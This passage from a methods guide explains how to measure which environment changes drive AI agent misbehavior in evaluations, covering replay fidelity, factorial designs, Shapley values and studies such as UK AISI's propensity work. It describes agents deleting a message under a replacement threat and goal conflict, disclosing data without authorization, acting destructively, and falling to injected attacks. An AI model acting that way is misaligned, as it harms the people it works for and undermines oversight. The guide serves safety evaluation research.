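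(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the observed share, n is the number of runs and z is 1.96. For 8 failures in 10 runs, the interval is about 49% to 94%. The simpler textbook formula, p ± z√(p(1 − p)/n), gives about 55% to 105%, but a failure rate can't exceed 100%. It also gives an interval of zero width when the agent never fails, however few runs there were.

| Deletions | 95% Wilson interval |
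|---|---|
| 1 of 1 | 21% to 100% |
| 8 of 10 | 49% to 94% |
| 38 of 50 | 63% to 86% |
| 0 of 10 | 0% to 28% |
| 0 of 50 | 0% to 7% |

Ten runs are enough to show that the deletion was not a fluke, but too few to measure how much the broken tool contributed. The interval for 8 deletions in 10 runs contains both 76%, the true rate with all four changes, and 60%, the true rate with the tool repaired.

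The formula assumes independent runs, so each one needs a freshly reset environment and new random draws. Fifty exact replays of one run count as only one observation. Liu and Lu ran each of their replays twice with the same fixed randomness, and they point out that such repeats test the machinery and do not estimate a probability of failure.

The evaluator also needs a baseline from the clean environment, with all the injected changes removed. If the agent deletes the message just as often there, the changes are not needed to explain the failure. The evaluator should alternate clean and altered runs, in case the provider updates the model's servers partway through.

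Pakhomov and Nijkamp show how a count of failures can mislead without a comparison. They used ActBench, a collection of 24,000 runs in which each attack on an agent has a harmless twin, to test whether attacks hidden in the responses of online services led to more unsafe actions than attacks hidden in local files, memory or tool descriptions. Service responses carried the attack in 84.9% of the 9,199 runs where it succeeded. However, they also carried it in 84.6% of the tasks, so the high share mostly reflected how the developers had built the benchmark. After adjustment for the type of attack and risky behavior, the odds of an unsafe action were 1.15 times as high for service responses, with an interval of 0.63 to 2.02, which doesn't establish an effect in either direction.

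Agents also failed more of the harmless twin tasks, which contained no attack, in the service group (13.5%) than in the local group (8.8%). Pakhomov and Nijkamp found the moment when the agent first saw the attack in 97% of the service runs but only 69% of the local ones. The local figure was just below the 70% minimum they had set before looking at the results, and they declared the comparison unusable.

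### What to record

Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, describe a single call to a model as

Y = D(P(· | S), R)

where S is everything the model receives, P gives the probabilities of its possible next tokens (words or pieces of words), D is the procedure that picks tokens from those probabilities, and R is the state of a pseudo-random number generator. Such a generator produces a long list of random-looking numbers from a starting value called a seed, and the same seed always produces the same list. With all of these fixed, along with the hardware and software that do the arithmetic, the output Y is fixed as well. An agent then acts on Y, and the result depends on the state of its environment. To restore a run, an evaluator therefore needs much more than a readable transcript.

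| Part of the run | What to save |
|---|---|
| Messages to the model | The complete input for each call, with the system prompt, tool definitions, retrieved documents and memory |
| Messages from the model | Each response exactly as it arrived |
| Tools | Each call with its arguments, result or error, and timing |
| Environment | Files, databases, running services, login sessions and the clock |
| Randomness | The seed and current position of every random stream |
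| Model | The exact version, the sampling settings, and the hardware and serving software where known |
| Harness | The code version, the rules for reading the model's output, retries and time limits |

Evaluators should record settings even when they use the defaults, because defaults can change between models. According to Anthropic's *What’s new in Claude Opus 5.5*, a request that doesn't specify how much effort the model should put into thinking runs at medium, whereas on Claude Opus 5 it ran at high. Some settings are no longer available. OpenRouter's *Claude 5 Sonnet Migration Guide* warns that the model ignores the temperature setting, which controls how randomly a model picks its tokens.

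Evaluators need exact copies of the model's responses because some include blocks of its reasoning, which the harness has to send back in later calls. Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* explains that on some Claude models, each block depends on the system prompt, the tools and every earlier message. If an evaluator removes an e-mail from the history, the blocks that follow no longer match it, and the model may be unable to use them. This doesn't always produce an error message. Anthropic checks for a match on every account using Claude Fable 5.2, but on Claude Opus 5.5 it checks only accounts created since August 31, 2026, so the same Opus 5.5 request can behave differently for two evaluators.

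Part of the environment can be outside the files and databases. Liu and Lu reconstructed one AppWorld run, in which the agent had logged in 20 times, in two ways. In one reconstruction every login produced the same access token, as in the original run, and in the other each login produced a new one. They ran the same short program on both, which logged out with the latest token and then tried to read and edit a playlist with the first. The app refused when the two tokens were the same and allowed the edit when they differed. The app kept its list of cancelled tokens in memory, so comparing the databases could not have revealed the problem.

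A restore can also fail silently. Pakhomov and Nijkamp copied saved AppWorld database files back into place, but the program kept using the versions already in memory and reported no error. They noticed only because they compared the restored contents with the saved ones. When they cleared the old versions from memory first, all 25 restored copies in a small test matched the saved ones.

If nobody saved the starting environment, it may be possible to rebuild it from the transcript. In *Trace2Eval* (2026), a system for turning real coding sessions into tests, an agent reconstructs the files and software, and the system repeats the recorded tool calls to check whether the results match. A second agent scores the agreement, where 1 means all the results are identical. This is a reasonable way to reject a bad reconstruction, but a perfect score shows only that the tools returned the same results.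 For example, the two AppWorld reconstructions with different tokens gave matching printed results until Liu and Lu ran their extra program.

### Why hosted models vary at temperature 0

On most hosted services, the same prompt can give different answers even at temperature 0, where the model always picks the token with the highest score. The variation begins with rounding. Computers store most numbers to a limited precision, so the order in which they add them can change the total. With three significant digits, 1,000 + 4 rounds to 1,000, and adding another 4 still gives 1,000. Adding the two 4s first gives 8, and 1,000 + 8 rounds to 1,010.

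*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, from Thinking Machines Lab, argues that when a language model generates text, the order usually varies because of the *batch size*. This is the number of requests a server processes together, and it rises and falls with demand. For speed, the software divides up its sums differently for different batch sizes. A user's answer can therefore depend on how many other people are using the service, even though the server would repeat its output exactly if it received the same full set of requests. The paper rejects the common assumption that the order varies because the parallel parts of a graphics processor finish at unpredictable times. The same matrix multiplication, repeated 1,000 times on the same processor, gave identical results.

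The laboratory asked the model Qwen3-235B to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0 and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens, then 992 gave his birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) explains that rounding can change the output in this way when two tokens have nearly equal scores. The difference hardly matters in an essay, but Hydari and Iqbal note that in an agent, one different token can lead to a different tool call, and every later step then starts from a different situation. An agent that makes hundreds of calls has many chances to diverge.

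*Batch-invariant* serving makes the software add numbers in the same order regardless of batch size. For example, it may always cut a long sum into pieces of 256 numbers, instead of choosing the size of the pieces to keep the processor busy. With it, all 1,000 of the laboratory's answers were identical, but a test workload that normally took 26 seconds took 42 with the better of the laboratory's two versions. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) puts the slowdown at about 34% in SGLang, a widely used serving program whose developers adopted the method. It also describes *LLM-42* (2026), which keeps the fast calculations but verifies the output and redoes parts where necessary, so that the slowdown affects only users who need repeatability.

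Batch-invariant serving also works at temperatures above 0. *Batch Invariance*, a documentation page for another serving program, vLLM, gives an example with a temperature of 0.7 and a fixed seed. An evaluator can therefore keep the agent's normal randomness, give each of 50 runs a different seed, and still repeat any one of them. The feature is in beta, and developers have tested it on certain models with downloadable weights, including versions of DeepSeek, Qwen and Llama. It doesn't make outputs match across different hardware. *Same Probe, Different Numbers* (2026) cites evidence that the type and number of processors, and the numerical precision, also change what models write at temperature 0.

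Evaluators who use a company's hosted model have less control. OpenAI describes its seed setting as a best effort and returns a fingerprint that changes when the company reconfigures its servers. Microsoft warns that answers often vary even when the seed and fingerprint match, and longer answers usually vary more. When Pakhomov and Nijkamp repeated identical requests to a hosted model with the same seed, none of four comparable calls gave the same response. A model they served themselves reproduced 34 of 34. The hosted sample is tiny, and because the service returned no fingerprint, they couldn't tell whether it had discarded the seed.

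### Exact replay and matching rates

In an *exact replay*, the restored agent takes the same actions and receives the same results as in the original run. A weaker standard is that restored runs match *in distribution*, meaning that each behavior occurs about as often as it would under the original conditions, though individual runs differ.

The weaker standard is enough for many questions, such as comparing deletion rates after step 9 with and without the replacement e-mail. The continuations without any alteration are called placebo continuations. To compare whole runs under different combinations of changes, she doesn't need to restore a run at all, as long as every run starts from the same environment.

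Exact replay is necessary for determining what a particular run would have done with one thing changed and the same random draws. If the unaltered replay already departs from the original, a difference in the altered replay could have come from the system running the agent rather than from the change. Even with exact replay, the answer depends on an assumption about the random draws, such as the Gumbel-Max model. Exact replay is also the right standard for finding a fault in the harness. There, the evaluator can feed in the recorded model responses, so variation in a hosted model doesn't matter.

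Both standards require measurement. *Replay fidelity* is the measured rate at which a restored run, left unaltered, behaves like the original. If the standard is matching rates, the evaluator should decide beforehand how large a difference she will accept, as Pakhomov and Nijkamp's proposed reporting rules require. Finding no significant difference in ten runs would be weak evidence that the rates match, because the intervals are so wide.

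### Identical snapshots that behaved differently

Pakhomov and Nijkamp's second measurement shows how a bad restore can pass a convincing check. They used AgentCE-Bench, a simulated environment in which tool calls can fail at random, and built their own system for saving and restoring it. They replaced the language model with a fixed script that contained the correct answers and retried failed calls, so any difference between runs had to come from the environment or the restore.

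They compared snapshots by their *hashes*, short codes calculated from each snapshot's contents. With random tool failures switched off, restored copies matched in all 108 distinct states, and the hashes revealed all 45 small, deliberate alterations.

They then let tools fail in 5% or 20% of calls and tested 24 states, taken one third or two thirds of the way through tasks from six domains. For each state, they restored five copies with identical hashes, started each with the live run's seed, and compared how the copies continued.

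| Comparison | States that differed, 5% tool failures | States that differed, 20% tool failures |
|---|---|---|
| Two fresh runs with the same seed | 0 of 24 | 0 of 24 |
| Restored copies with one another | 0 of 24 | 0 of 24 |
| Restored copy with the live run | 9 of 24 | 20 of 24 |
| State rebuilt by repeating the recorded actions, with the live run | 0 of 24 | 0 of 24 |
| Restored copy with the random stream's position, with the live run | 0 of 24 | 0 of 24 |
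| Final grade, in any of these comparisons | 0 of 24 | 0 of 24 |

The snapshots did not include the position in the random number stream. Suppose the live run had used 12 random numbers by the time of the snapshot. The 13th would determine whether its next tool call succeeded, but a restored copy with the same seed would start again from the first. All five copies restarted this way, so they matched one another exactly while using the wrong random numbers. Pakhomov and Nijkamp expected unrelated random numbers to produce differences from the live run in about 45% and 84% of states, and the observed rates were close to these. Saving the stream's position and restoring it before each continuation removed every divergence.

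Hashes could not detect the problem because they cover only what is in the snapshot. Comparing the copies with each other could not detect it either, because they all lacked the same information. The researchers needed to compare the copies with something that did not come from the snapshot, either the live run or a state rebuilt by repeating the recorded actions from the start.

Comparing final grades would have suggested perfect fidelity, because the script retried failed calls until they succeeded and so reached the same grade whether a tool failed once or three times. A language model might not keep retrying. If the mailbox agent deletes the message only after a third archive error, a restore that changes the pattern of errors could change the outcome. Pakhomov and Nijkamp did not test whether such differences affect a real model's behavior. They also chose the 24 states to cover different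 conditions, so the figures do not estimate how often restores fail in general.

In Liu and Lu's larger test, the number of runs that matched the originals depended heavily on what they compared. They repeated the recorded actions of 71 failed AppWorld runs without calling a model. With the original settings as far as they could reconstruct them, 42 runs matched on printed results, database changes and the checker's verdict. When they also reset the random number generator before every step, 68 matched. Most of the difference between these totals came from login tokens whose expiry times printed differently. When they compared only database changes and the verdict, 66 runs matched without the resets and 70 with them. On the verdict alone, 70 matched either way.

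Ignoring the expiry times is risky because a live agent reads printed results and might react to them. The four runs that still separated the two methods also had real differences in their stored phone data, even though their printed results and verdicts matched. In the run with 20 logins, both reconstructions matched on printed results, database contents and verdict, but an identical password reset request then stored different data in each. Setting the random number generator to the same state before the request removed the difference. An evaluator who plans to continue the agent from a restored state should therefore let the unaltered replay run for several more steps before relying on the match.

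## Testing the changes alone and in combination

Once the evaluator can trust her outcome check and start every run from the same environment, she can switch changes on and off and compare the misbehavior rates. The effect she measures for a change depends on what else is present when she switches it. She can add one change to a clean environment, remove one from the full set, test every combination, or test a selection of combinations. In the mailbox example, these designs give different answers about whether the broken tool matters more than the replacement e-mail, and more runs would not resolve the difference.

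### Adding one change or removing one

Suppose the evaluator starts with a clean mailbox and tests each change by itself. The replacement e-mail (A), the goal (B) and the filler (D) each leave the deletion rate at 0, and the broken tool (C) raises it to 0.40. She would conclude that only the tool is dangerous, and would miss that A and B together cause deletion more often than the tool does.

She could instead start with all four changes and remove one at a time. The resulting fall in the misbehavior rate, called the *leave-one-out effect*, is 0.76 − 0.40 = 0.36 for A, the same for B, 0.76 − 0.60 = 0.16 for C, and 0 for D. Now A and B look more than twice as important as the tool.

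These effects sum to 0.88, although the total rate is 0.76. Out of 100 runs, the sum counts 36 twice because the goal and the threat together are the only trigger in those runs, so removing either one prevents the deletion. It leaves out the 24 overdetermined runs, in which no single removal prevents the deletion. That gives 76 + 36 − 24 = 88. Because the two errors can cancel, even a sum that matched the total would not prove that the changes act separately.

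Adding one change by itself tests whether it is enough to cause the misbehavior. Removing one change while keeping the others tests whether undoing it alone would help in this environment. Running both tests on four changes takes ten batches of runs. If the two results differ for a change, its effect depends on the other changes. A has no effect alone but an effect of 0.36 when the others are present, so it must need at least one of them. C's effect falls from 0.40 alone to 0.16 with the others present, so at least one of them must produce part of the same effect. These tests don't show which of the other changes interact with A or C.

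### Testing every combination

A *full factorial* design covers every combination of the changes, or 2⁴ = 16 batches for the mailbox. Walwyn, Kingkaew and colleagues (2026), in *Factorial clinical trials in the presence and absence of plausible statistical interactions*, trace the case for such designs to the statistician Ronald Fisher. Fisher argued that experimenters usually have no grounds for assuming one factor acts independently of the others, and that a result holds more widely if other conditions varied during the experiment.

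From the full set of rates, the evaluator can calculate a change's *main effect*, which is its effect averaged over every combination of the other changes. D has no effect, so only the four combinations of B and C matter for A. Adding A raises the rate by 0 in a clean mailbox, by 0.60 when B is present, by 0 when C is present, and by 0.36 when both are present. A's main effect is the average of these, 0.24. By the same method, B's main effect is 0.24 and C's is 0.34.

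She can also measure an *interaction*, where the effect of one change depends on whether another is present. For two changes this is a difference between differences:

interaction of A and B = (rate with A and B − rate with B) − (rate with A − rate with neither)

With the tool working, this is (0.60 − 0) − (0 − 0) = 0.60. With the tool broken, it is (0.76 − 0.40) − (0.40 − 0.40) = 0.36. Some textbooks halve these figures, so evaluators should check the definition before comparing studies.

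The interaction between A and B shrinks when the tool is broken, even though the two triggers are independent. This happens because a message can only be deleted once. In 24 of 100 runs, both triggers fire and the second has no message left to delete. If we multiply the chances of survival (0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24) instead of adding the chances of deletion, the triggers don't interact. Whether two changes interact therefore depends partly on the scale, so a claim that they interfere with each other should specify the scale.

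Some researchers instead use factorial designs to answer more than one question with the same subjects, assuming that interactions are absent. The ISIS-2 trial assigned 17,187 patients with suspected heart attacks to receive streptokinase, aspirin, both or neither. Its investigators assumed that the two drugs worked independently, so they could use every patient to assess both. An evaluator who assumed the same about the mailbox would report that the replacement e-mail alone adds 0.24 to the deletion rate, when it adds nothing on its own.

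### Dividing the total with Shapley values

An evaluator may want shares that add up to the whole rise in misbehavior. *Shapley values* provide them. Imagine switching the changes on one after another and crediting each with the rise that follows. The credit depends on the order, so we average over every possible order:

| Order | A adds | B adds | C adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 0 | 0.60 | 0.16 |
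| A, C, B | 0 | 0.36 | 0.40 |
| B, A, C | 0.60 | 0 | 0.16 |
| B, C, A | 0.36 | 0 | 0.40 |
| C, A, B | 0 | 0.36 | 0.40 |
| C, B, A | 0.36 | 0 | 0.40 |
| Average | 0.22 | 0.22 | 0.32 |

Each row sums to 0.76, so the averages do too. D adds nothing wherever it comes in the order, so its value is 0 and we can leave it out. *All Leaks Count, Some Count More* (2026), which applies the method to claims in a model's reasoning, gives the general formula:

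φᵢ = Σ [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

Here n is the number of changes, v(S) is the misbehavior rate with only the changes in set S present, and the sum runs over every set S that does not contain change i. The fraction is the share of orders in which the changes in S, and no others, come before change i.

| Measure | A | B | C | Sum | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
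| Adding one | 0 | 0 | 0.40 | 0.40 | Is this change enough by itself? |
| Removing one | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.16 | 0.88 | Would removing only this change help here? |
| Main effect | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.34 | 0.82 | What does it do on average across the combinations? |
| Shapley value | 0.22 | 0.22 | 0.32 | 0.76 | How can we divide the whole rise? |

C scores higher than A on every measure except the leave-one-out effect, because the credit for one trigger is split between A and B, while all the credit for the other goes to C. This makes Shapley values a poor guide to choosing repairs. C has the largest Shapley value, but repairing the tool lowers the rate only to 0.60, while removing the replacement e-mail lowers it to 0.40.

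The values also depend on how the evaluator divides the environment into changes. If she treats the goal and the threat as a single change, the combined change gets (0.60 + 0.36)/2 = 0.48 and the tool gets (0.40 + 0.16)/2 = 0.28, so the order reverses even though the agent's behavior is the same.

Dividing responsibility among the steps of a run poses the same difficulty, and Shah uses Shapley values to do it. When a failure needs two bad steps together, testing each step while the other stays bad makes both look fully responsible, with effects that sum to about 2. If the agent instead chooses the other step afresh in each test, both look irrelevant. Each step's Shapley value is 0.5.

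An exact calculation requires the rate for every combination of changes. With 12 changes that are each either on or off, that means 4,096 rates. Shah instead estimates the values from a random sample of orders and pairs each order with its reverse to reduce noise. He avoids the common shortcut of stopping partway through an order once the total seems settled, because it can miss a later step that has a large effect.

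### Testing only some of the combinations

A *fractional factorial* design tests a carefully chosen subset of the possible combinations. Walwyn and colleagues describe ENACT, an experiment with 638 healthcare staff that tested six ways of modifying feedback reports using 32 of the 64 combinations. Testing fewer combinations causes *aliasing*, which means that some effects are impossible to tell apart because they always appear together in the data.

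In the mailbox example, running only the eight combinations with an even number of changes (none, AB, AC, AD, BC, BD, CD and ABCD) would give a misleading result. The average deletion rate would be (0 + 0 + 0.40 + 0.76)/4 = 0.29 with the filler and (0 + 0.60 + 0.40 + 0.40)/4 = 0.35 without it, so the filler would appear to prevent deletions even though it has no effect. These eight combinations can't separate the filler's effect from the three-way interaction of A, B and C, which is negative because the two triggers overlap. Fractional designs work well when such higher-order interactions are negligible, but evaluators are often trying to find out whether they are.

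*Random assignment* avoids a fixed pattern of this kind. For each run, the evaluator decides by chance whether each change is present, independently of the others. With enough runs, the other changes appear about equally often in runs with and without the filler. She does not have to cover every combination, so the method suits studies with many changes, but combinations that never come up remain untested. A failure that needs five particular changes would appear in only 1 in 32 runs if each change had an even chance of being present.

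The results depend on how often she includes each change. When each change has a 50% chance of being included, A's average effect is 0.24. If she gave the agent a goal in 89% of runs, A's average effect would be about 0.43, because A would more often occur with the goal it needs to have an effect. A study should therefore report how often each change was present.

### Estimating effects with logistic regression

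Researchers usually analyze randomly assigned changes with *logistic regression*. It works with odds, the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. For the mailbox, where P is the deletion rate and A, B, C and D equal 1 if the change is present and 0 if not, the basic version is

log(P / (1 − P)) = b + c_A·A + c_B·B + c_C·C + c_D·D

The software finds the b and coefficients that best fit the runs. Raising e to the power of a coefficient gives an *odds ratio*, the factor by which that change multiplies the odds of deletion. With the other three changes present, adding A raises the odds from 0.40/0.60 = 0.67 to 0.76/0.24 = 3.17, an odds ratio of 4.75. The odds ratio for C, with the other three present, is 2.11.

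Järviniemi and colleagues prefer odds ratios to differences in rates because a rise from 1% to 5% is a much bigger relative change than a rise from 50% to 54%, though both are four percentage points. An odds ratio of 2 roughly means going from 1% to 2%, from 33% to 50%, or from 96% to 98%. Readers easily mistake an odds ratio for a ratio of rates, but the two are close only when misbehavior is rare. For example, an odds ratio of 1.5 turns a rate of 1% into about 1.5%, but 50% into 60%.

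The basic equation gives each change the same odds ratio in every environment, which is false for A and B. To allow for an interaction, the evaluator adds a term that is active only when both are present:

log(P / (1 − P)) = b + c_A·A + c_B·B + c_C·C + c_D·D + c_AB·A·B

The odds ratio for the new term is the factor by which B's presence multiplies A's odds ratio. She can also add a three-way term, c_ABC·A·B·C, if she includes all the pairwise terms. An, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLMs Vulnerable to Preference-Undermining Attacks (PUA)?*, used this kind of equation to study manipulative prompts. They combined two system instructions, one favoring truth and one favoring agreement, with four styles of pressure that could each be on or off. Their equation lets the effect of each style depend on the system instruction but has no terms for pairs of styles, so it can't show whether two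 styles, such as insults and demands for obedience, reinforce each other.

The meaning of a coefficient also depends on how the evaluator codes the changes. If they are coded as 0 and 1 and the equation includes the interaction, c_A describes A's effect when B is absent. A reader could wrongly conclude from a c_A near zero that the replacement e-mail is harmless. An and colleagues code each factor as −1 or +1, so the coefficient describes an average effect. Because −1 and +1 are two units apart, the full effect on the log odds is twice the coefficient.

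When a misbehavior rate is exactly zero, the odds ratio becomes infinite. Järviniemi and colleagues keep the estimates finite with a Bayesian version of the regression, which starts with a mild assumption about the coefficients and updates it with the data. For a factor with two values, they assume a 95% probability that the odds ratio is between about 1/16 and 16. When a model almost never misbehaves, the estimate largely reflects this assumption.

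*WorkWorlds* (2026), a test of agents in a simulated company, converts its results back into percentage points by using the fitted equation to predict every observation under both conditions, averaging each set of predictions and taking the difference. It also accounts for the fact that results from the same task tend to be similar. A thousand runs in one mailbox give a precise estimate for that mailbox but little evidence about other environments.

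### How many runs are enough?

Suppose the evaluator wants to know whether the goal and threat together are a stronger trigger than the broken tool. The true rates are p₁ = 0.6 and p₂ = 0.4. She wants no more than a 5% chance of declaring a difference when none exists (the significance level) and an 80% chance of detecting this one (the power). The number of runs she needs in each arm, or group, is

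n = (1.96·√(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.84·√(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)))² / (p₁ − p₂)²

where p̄ is the average of the two rates, and 1.96 and 0.84 come from the chosen significance level and power. This gives (1.386 + 0.582)²/0.04 = 96.8, so she needs 97 runs per arm.

| Comparison | Rates | Runs per arm |
|---|---|---|
| Removing A from the full set | 0.76 and 0.40 | 29 |
| A and B against C alone | 0.60 and 0.40 | 97 |
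| Removing C from the full set | 0.76 and 0.60 | 133 |
| A rare behavior that doubles | 0.02 and 0.01 | About 2,300 |

With 50 runs per arm, she would miss the effect of repairing the tool about 60% of the time, so a result of "no significant effect" would be weak evidence that the repair made no difference.

A factorial design needs fewer runs because every run counts toward every comparison. Removing one of the four changes at a time, with 97 runs per arm, takes five batches, or 485 runs. Running each of the 16 combinations 13 times takes 208 runs and gives 104 with each change and 104 without it. The advantage is smaller if averaging over the other changes dilutes the effect, as it does for A, whose main effect is 0.24 compared with a leave-one-out effect of 0.36.

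In a design with two changes, estimating their interaction (the difference between one change's effect with and without the other) as precisely as a main effect takes about four times as many runs. Many studies with enough runs to measure main effects therefore have little chance of detecting moderate interactions.

Testing several changes also makes a false alarm more likely. If none of four changes has an effect, four independent tests at the 5% level have a 19% chance of producing at least one false alarm. With 12 changes and their 66 pairs, the chance is 98%. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% by the number of tests. For four tests, this raises the number of runs needed per arm in the example from 97 to 138.

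Holm's method limits the chance of any false finding to 5%, as the Bonferroni correction does, but is less likely to miss a real effect. Suppose an evaluator tests four changes and gets p-values (the probabilities of results at least this extreme if a change had no effect) of 0.001 for A, 0.004 for B, 0.03 for C and 0.60 for D. She compares the smallest with 0.05/4, the next with 0.05/3, and so on, stopping at the first failure. A and B pass, but C fails because 0.03 is more than 0.05/2. The Benjamini–Hochberg method limits the expected share of false findings. With this method, she compares the p-values, from smallest to largest, with 0.0125, 0.025, 0.0375 and 0.05, and accepts everything up to the largest one that passes, which here includes C. The Benjamini–Hochberg method is reasonable for choosing candidates for further tests, but Holm's method is better for a final claim about the cause.

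### The UK AI Security Institute's study

Järviniemi and colleagues carried out the largest of these studies, published in April 2026. They varied 12 factors, some with as many as eight possible values, which allows about 7.4 million combinations. Their 628,653 randomly assigned samples, spread over 23 models and 11 environments, could cover only a small part of these. The researchers registered their main questions and analysis in advance.

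The researchers called six factors strategic because theories of misalignment predict that an agent pursuing its own goals would respond to them. The other six served as a comparison.

| Factor | What varied | What they found |
|---|---|---|
| *Strategic* | | |
| Goal instruction | Whether the system prompt states a goal | Among the largest effects; odds ratio of roughly 1.5 |
| Goal conflict | Whether humans in the scenario want something different | Among the largest effects; odds ratio of roughly 1.5 |
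| Threat | Replacement, a milder threat or none | Less consistent across models and environments |
| Reasoning privacy | Whether humans can supposedly see the model's reasoning | Less consistent |
| Oversight | Whether a human will review the actions | Seldom large, and inconsistent |
| Efficacy | Whether the misbehavior would achieve its purpose | Small |
| *Non-strategic* | | |
| Instruction against misalignment | From encouraging creativity to forbidding deception and sabotage | Among the largest effects |
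| Independence instruction | From acting alone to always consulting humans | Among the largest effects |
| Reasoning instruction | How to think about the task | Mostly in the expected direction |
| Filler | How much irrelevant content is present | Differed between companies' models |
| Date | When the scenario takes place | No consistent direction |
| Reasoning tag | The label around the model's reasoning | Very small |

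A stated goal or a goal conflict increased misbehavior in 92% of the cases where it had a clear effect on a given model in a given environment. Efficacy had only a small effect, although an agent that misbehaves to achieve something should care whether it will work. The researchers took this as some evidence that the misbehavior was not strongly driven by its expected consequences. They also warned that the efficacy cues were subtler than the threats and conflicts, which often filled several paragraphs, and that the models may not have understood these cues as intended.

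To compare the two groups of factors, they measured how much better the regression predicted behavior when it included the strategic factors, the non-strategic ones, or both. If we call these improvements s, n and t, the strategic share is

(s + (t − n)) / 2t

This is a Shapley value with two players. It averages what the strategic factors add alone and what they add to the other factors, then divides by the total. The strategic share was slightly over half on average and between 30% and 70% for most of the 17 models with enough data. The nearly even split shows that both groups matter, but UK AISI acknowledges that a different choice of factors might have changed it.

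The results for more capable models depend heavily on a few scenarios. When the researchers left out four environments in which the supposed misbehavior might have been innocent, the effects of goal instructions and goal conflict became much smaller in the more capable half of the models. Strategic factors also explained less of those models' behavior. Most other results hardly changed. The study found no general trend toward more strategic behavior in more capable models, and its evidence that they are more sensitive to goal conflict comes largely from the purchasing e-mail scenario.

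The study provides little evidence about combinations. The researchers ran one exploratory test of whether efficacy mattered more when the model had a goal, lacked oversight or received certain reasoning instructions, and found no significant interactions. They did not look further, partly because they expected interactions to be smaller than main effects and to average out across models and environments. That is reasonable for a study of general tendencies, but averaging could hide an interaction that an evaluator needs to explain one failure in one environment.

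They also list several limits:

- They found it hard to build environments in which all the factors could vary independently. Some environments lacked certain factors, and several were versions of the same scenario.
- They had designed the environments to produce misbehavior, so the results may not carry over to ordinary use. They took steps to limit circular analysis, in which researchers select conditions because they produced a failure and then treat the fall after a removal as evidence.
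- Some models suspected a test. In 6,794 transcripts from Claude Opus 4.5, an LLM judge found at least a suspicion in 30%.
- Much of the misbehavior was mild, and comparing models with very different abilities and misbehavior rates was difficult.

A member of the team discusses a more basic limit in *Methodology for inferring propensities of LLMs*. It is easier to show that a model can misbehave than to show that it does so for the reasons that theories of misalignment predict. Telling the two apart requires an explicit account of how the model makes decisions, which the study did not provide.

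### How large are interactions in real agents?

Other studies have found interactions too large to ignore. *Workerville* (Luo, Mao and colleagues, 2026) placed agents in a simulated workplace and varied the supervisor's behavior, the messages from other agents and the contents of each agent's long-term memory. Each of these three factors could be protective, neutral or harmful. The study tested six models on 210 tasks under 16 of the 27 possible combinations.

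The agents disclosed information without authorization in 16.5% of applicable runs when no condition was harmful, 60.1% when two were, and 50.3% when all three were. Each of the three harmful pairs produced more disclosures, destructive actions and poor work than all three conditions together, and all nine differences remained significant after Holm's correction. An evaluator who started with all three harmful conditions and removed any one of them would therefore see more misbehavior. She might conclude that each condition protected against misbehavior, although changing any one of them from protective to harmful raised the rate by at least 21 percentage points in the study's other comparisons.

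Combining good influences could also make behavior worse. When Luo and colleagues added a supportive supervisor and protective colleagues to a harmful memory, unauthorized disclosure rose by 9.5 percentage points and poor work by 16.2. They suggest that harmful conditions may saturate, so that adding another mainly creates repetition or conflict, but they did not test this explanation.

Interactions can also depend on the agent. *What Structurally Breaks an Agent?* (2026) describes an experiment that tested 192 combinations of conditions in tool-use tasks. In one group of tasks, the factors included the task's "active width" and whether the agent received a snapshot of the current state or only a history of events. With one controller, which chooses the agent's actions, the effect of width changed by 98 percentage points depending on the type of feedback. With another controller, the effect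 of width was the same for both types of feedback.

Even a main effect can change direction from one model to another. *SameFact* (2026) tested whether models respond differently to the same safety facts presented through different interfaces. A factor the paper labels "choice" increased sensitivity to the facts by 20.4 percentage points in DeepSeek's model and reduced it by 6.3 points in Gemma. Both 95% intervals excluded zero, so an average over the two models would not accurately describe either one.

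*More Is Not Always Better* (Liu, 2026) offers evidence for using simpler statistical models. Liu tested all 32 combinations of five harness components (planning, tools, memory, structured reasoning and self-reflection) and measured how well the agent answered questions. An equation with only main effects explained 91.6% of the variation in a small Llama model's scores. Adding the ten pairwise interactions made the equation worse at predicting combinations left out of the fit, because fitting it then meant estimating 16 numbers from 32 averages.

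Liu's conclusion that practitioners can assess each component independently is stronger than the results support. Tool use accounted for 70% of the total size of the Shapley values, so an equation that was accurate for tool use would fit well even if it was wrong about much else. Liu also looked for cases in which a component helped more when added to a larger set than to a smaller one. In 18 of the 20 most extreme cases, the component was harmful in the smaller set and helpful in the larger one. An equation that fits well overall can therefore still be wrong about a particular combination.

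### Breaking successful runs on purpose

In *VERSE*, Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026) tested changes to individual steps in 297 runs in which a coding agent had solved a software problem. For each test, they replayed the original run once to confirm that it still solved the problem, then inserted a fault into a single step and replayed the run again. The 15 kinds of fault included corrupted tool arguments, a deleted edit and a subtly wrong repair.

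Of 3,868 single faults, 35.7% turned success into failure. Faults in tool calls, logic and edits caused failure in 44% to 50% of cases, while faults in the agent's context did so in only 6.7%. Duplicating a retry loop caused failure in 99.2% of cases, and truncating the context in 0.4%. The overall rate therefore depends on which faults the researchers chose and how often they used each one.

Each original run was replayed only once, so some failures could be ordinary variation in runs that usually succeed. But the very low failure rate for truncated context suggests that replaying a run seldom caused failure by itself, at least with that fault. The experiment measured whether the agent solved the problem, so it doesn't show how often such faults lead to deception or other misbehavior.

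The researchers then inserted faults in pairs. Across 780 insertions, three selected pairs caused failure 81.0% of the time, more than either fault alone. The faults in a pair may have reinforced each other, or each may have caused failure often enough by itself to explain the result. Two independent faults that each cause failure 35.7% of the time would together cause it 1 − 0.643² = 59% of the time, but two with individual rates of 56% would reach 81% without any interaction. To tell these explanations apart, an evaluator needs the separate failure rate of each fault in a pair, measured on the same runs.

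## Shrinking the changes to a minimal failing set

An evaluator can test all 16 combinations of four changes, but 32 changes have more than 4 billion combinations. *Delta debugging* avoids testing most of them. It starts from an environment in which the agent misbehaves and removes changes for as long as the misbehavior persists, which leaves a minimal failing set.

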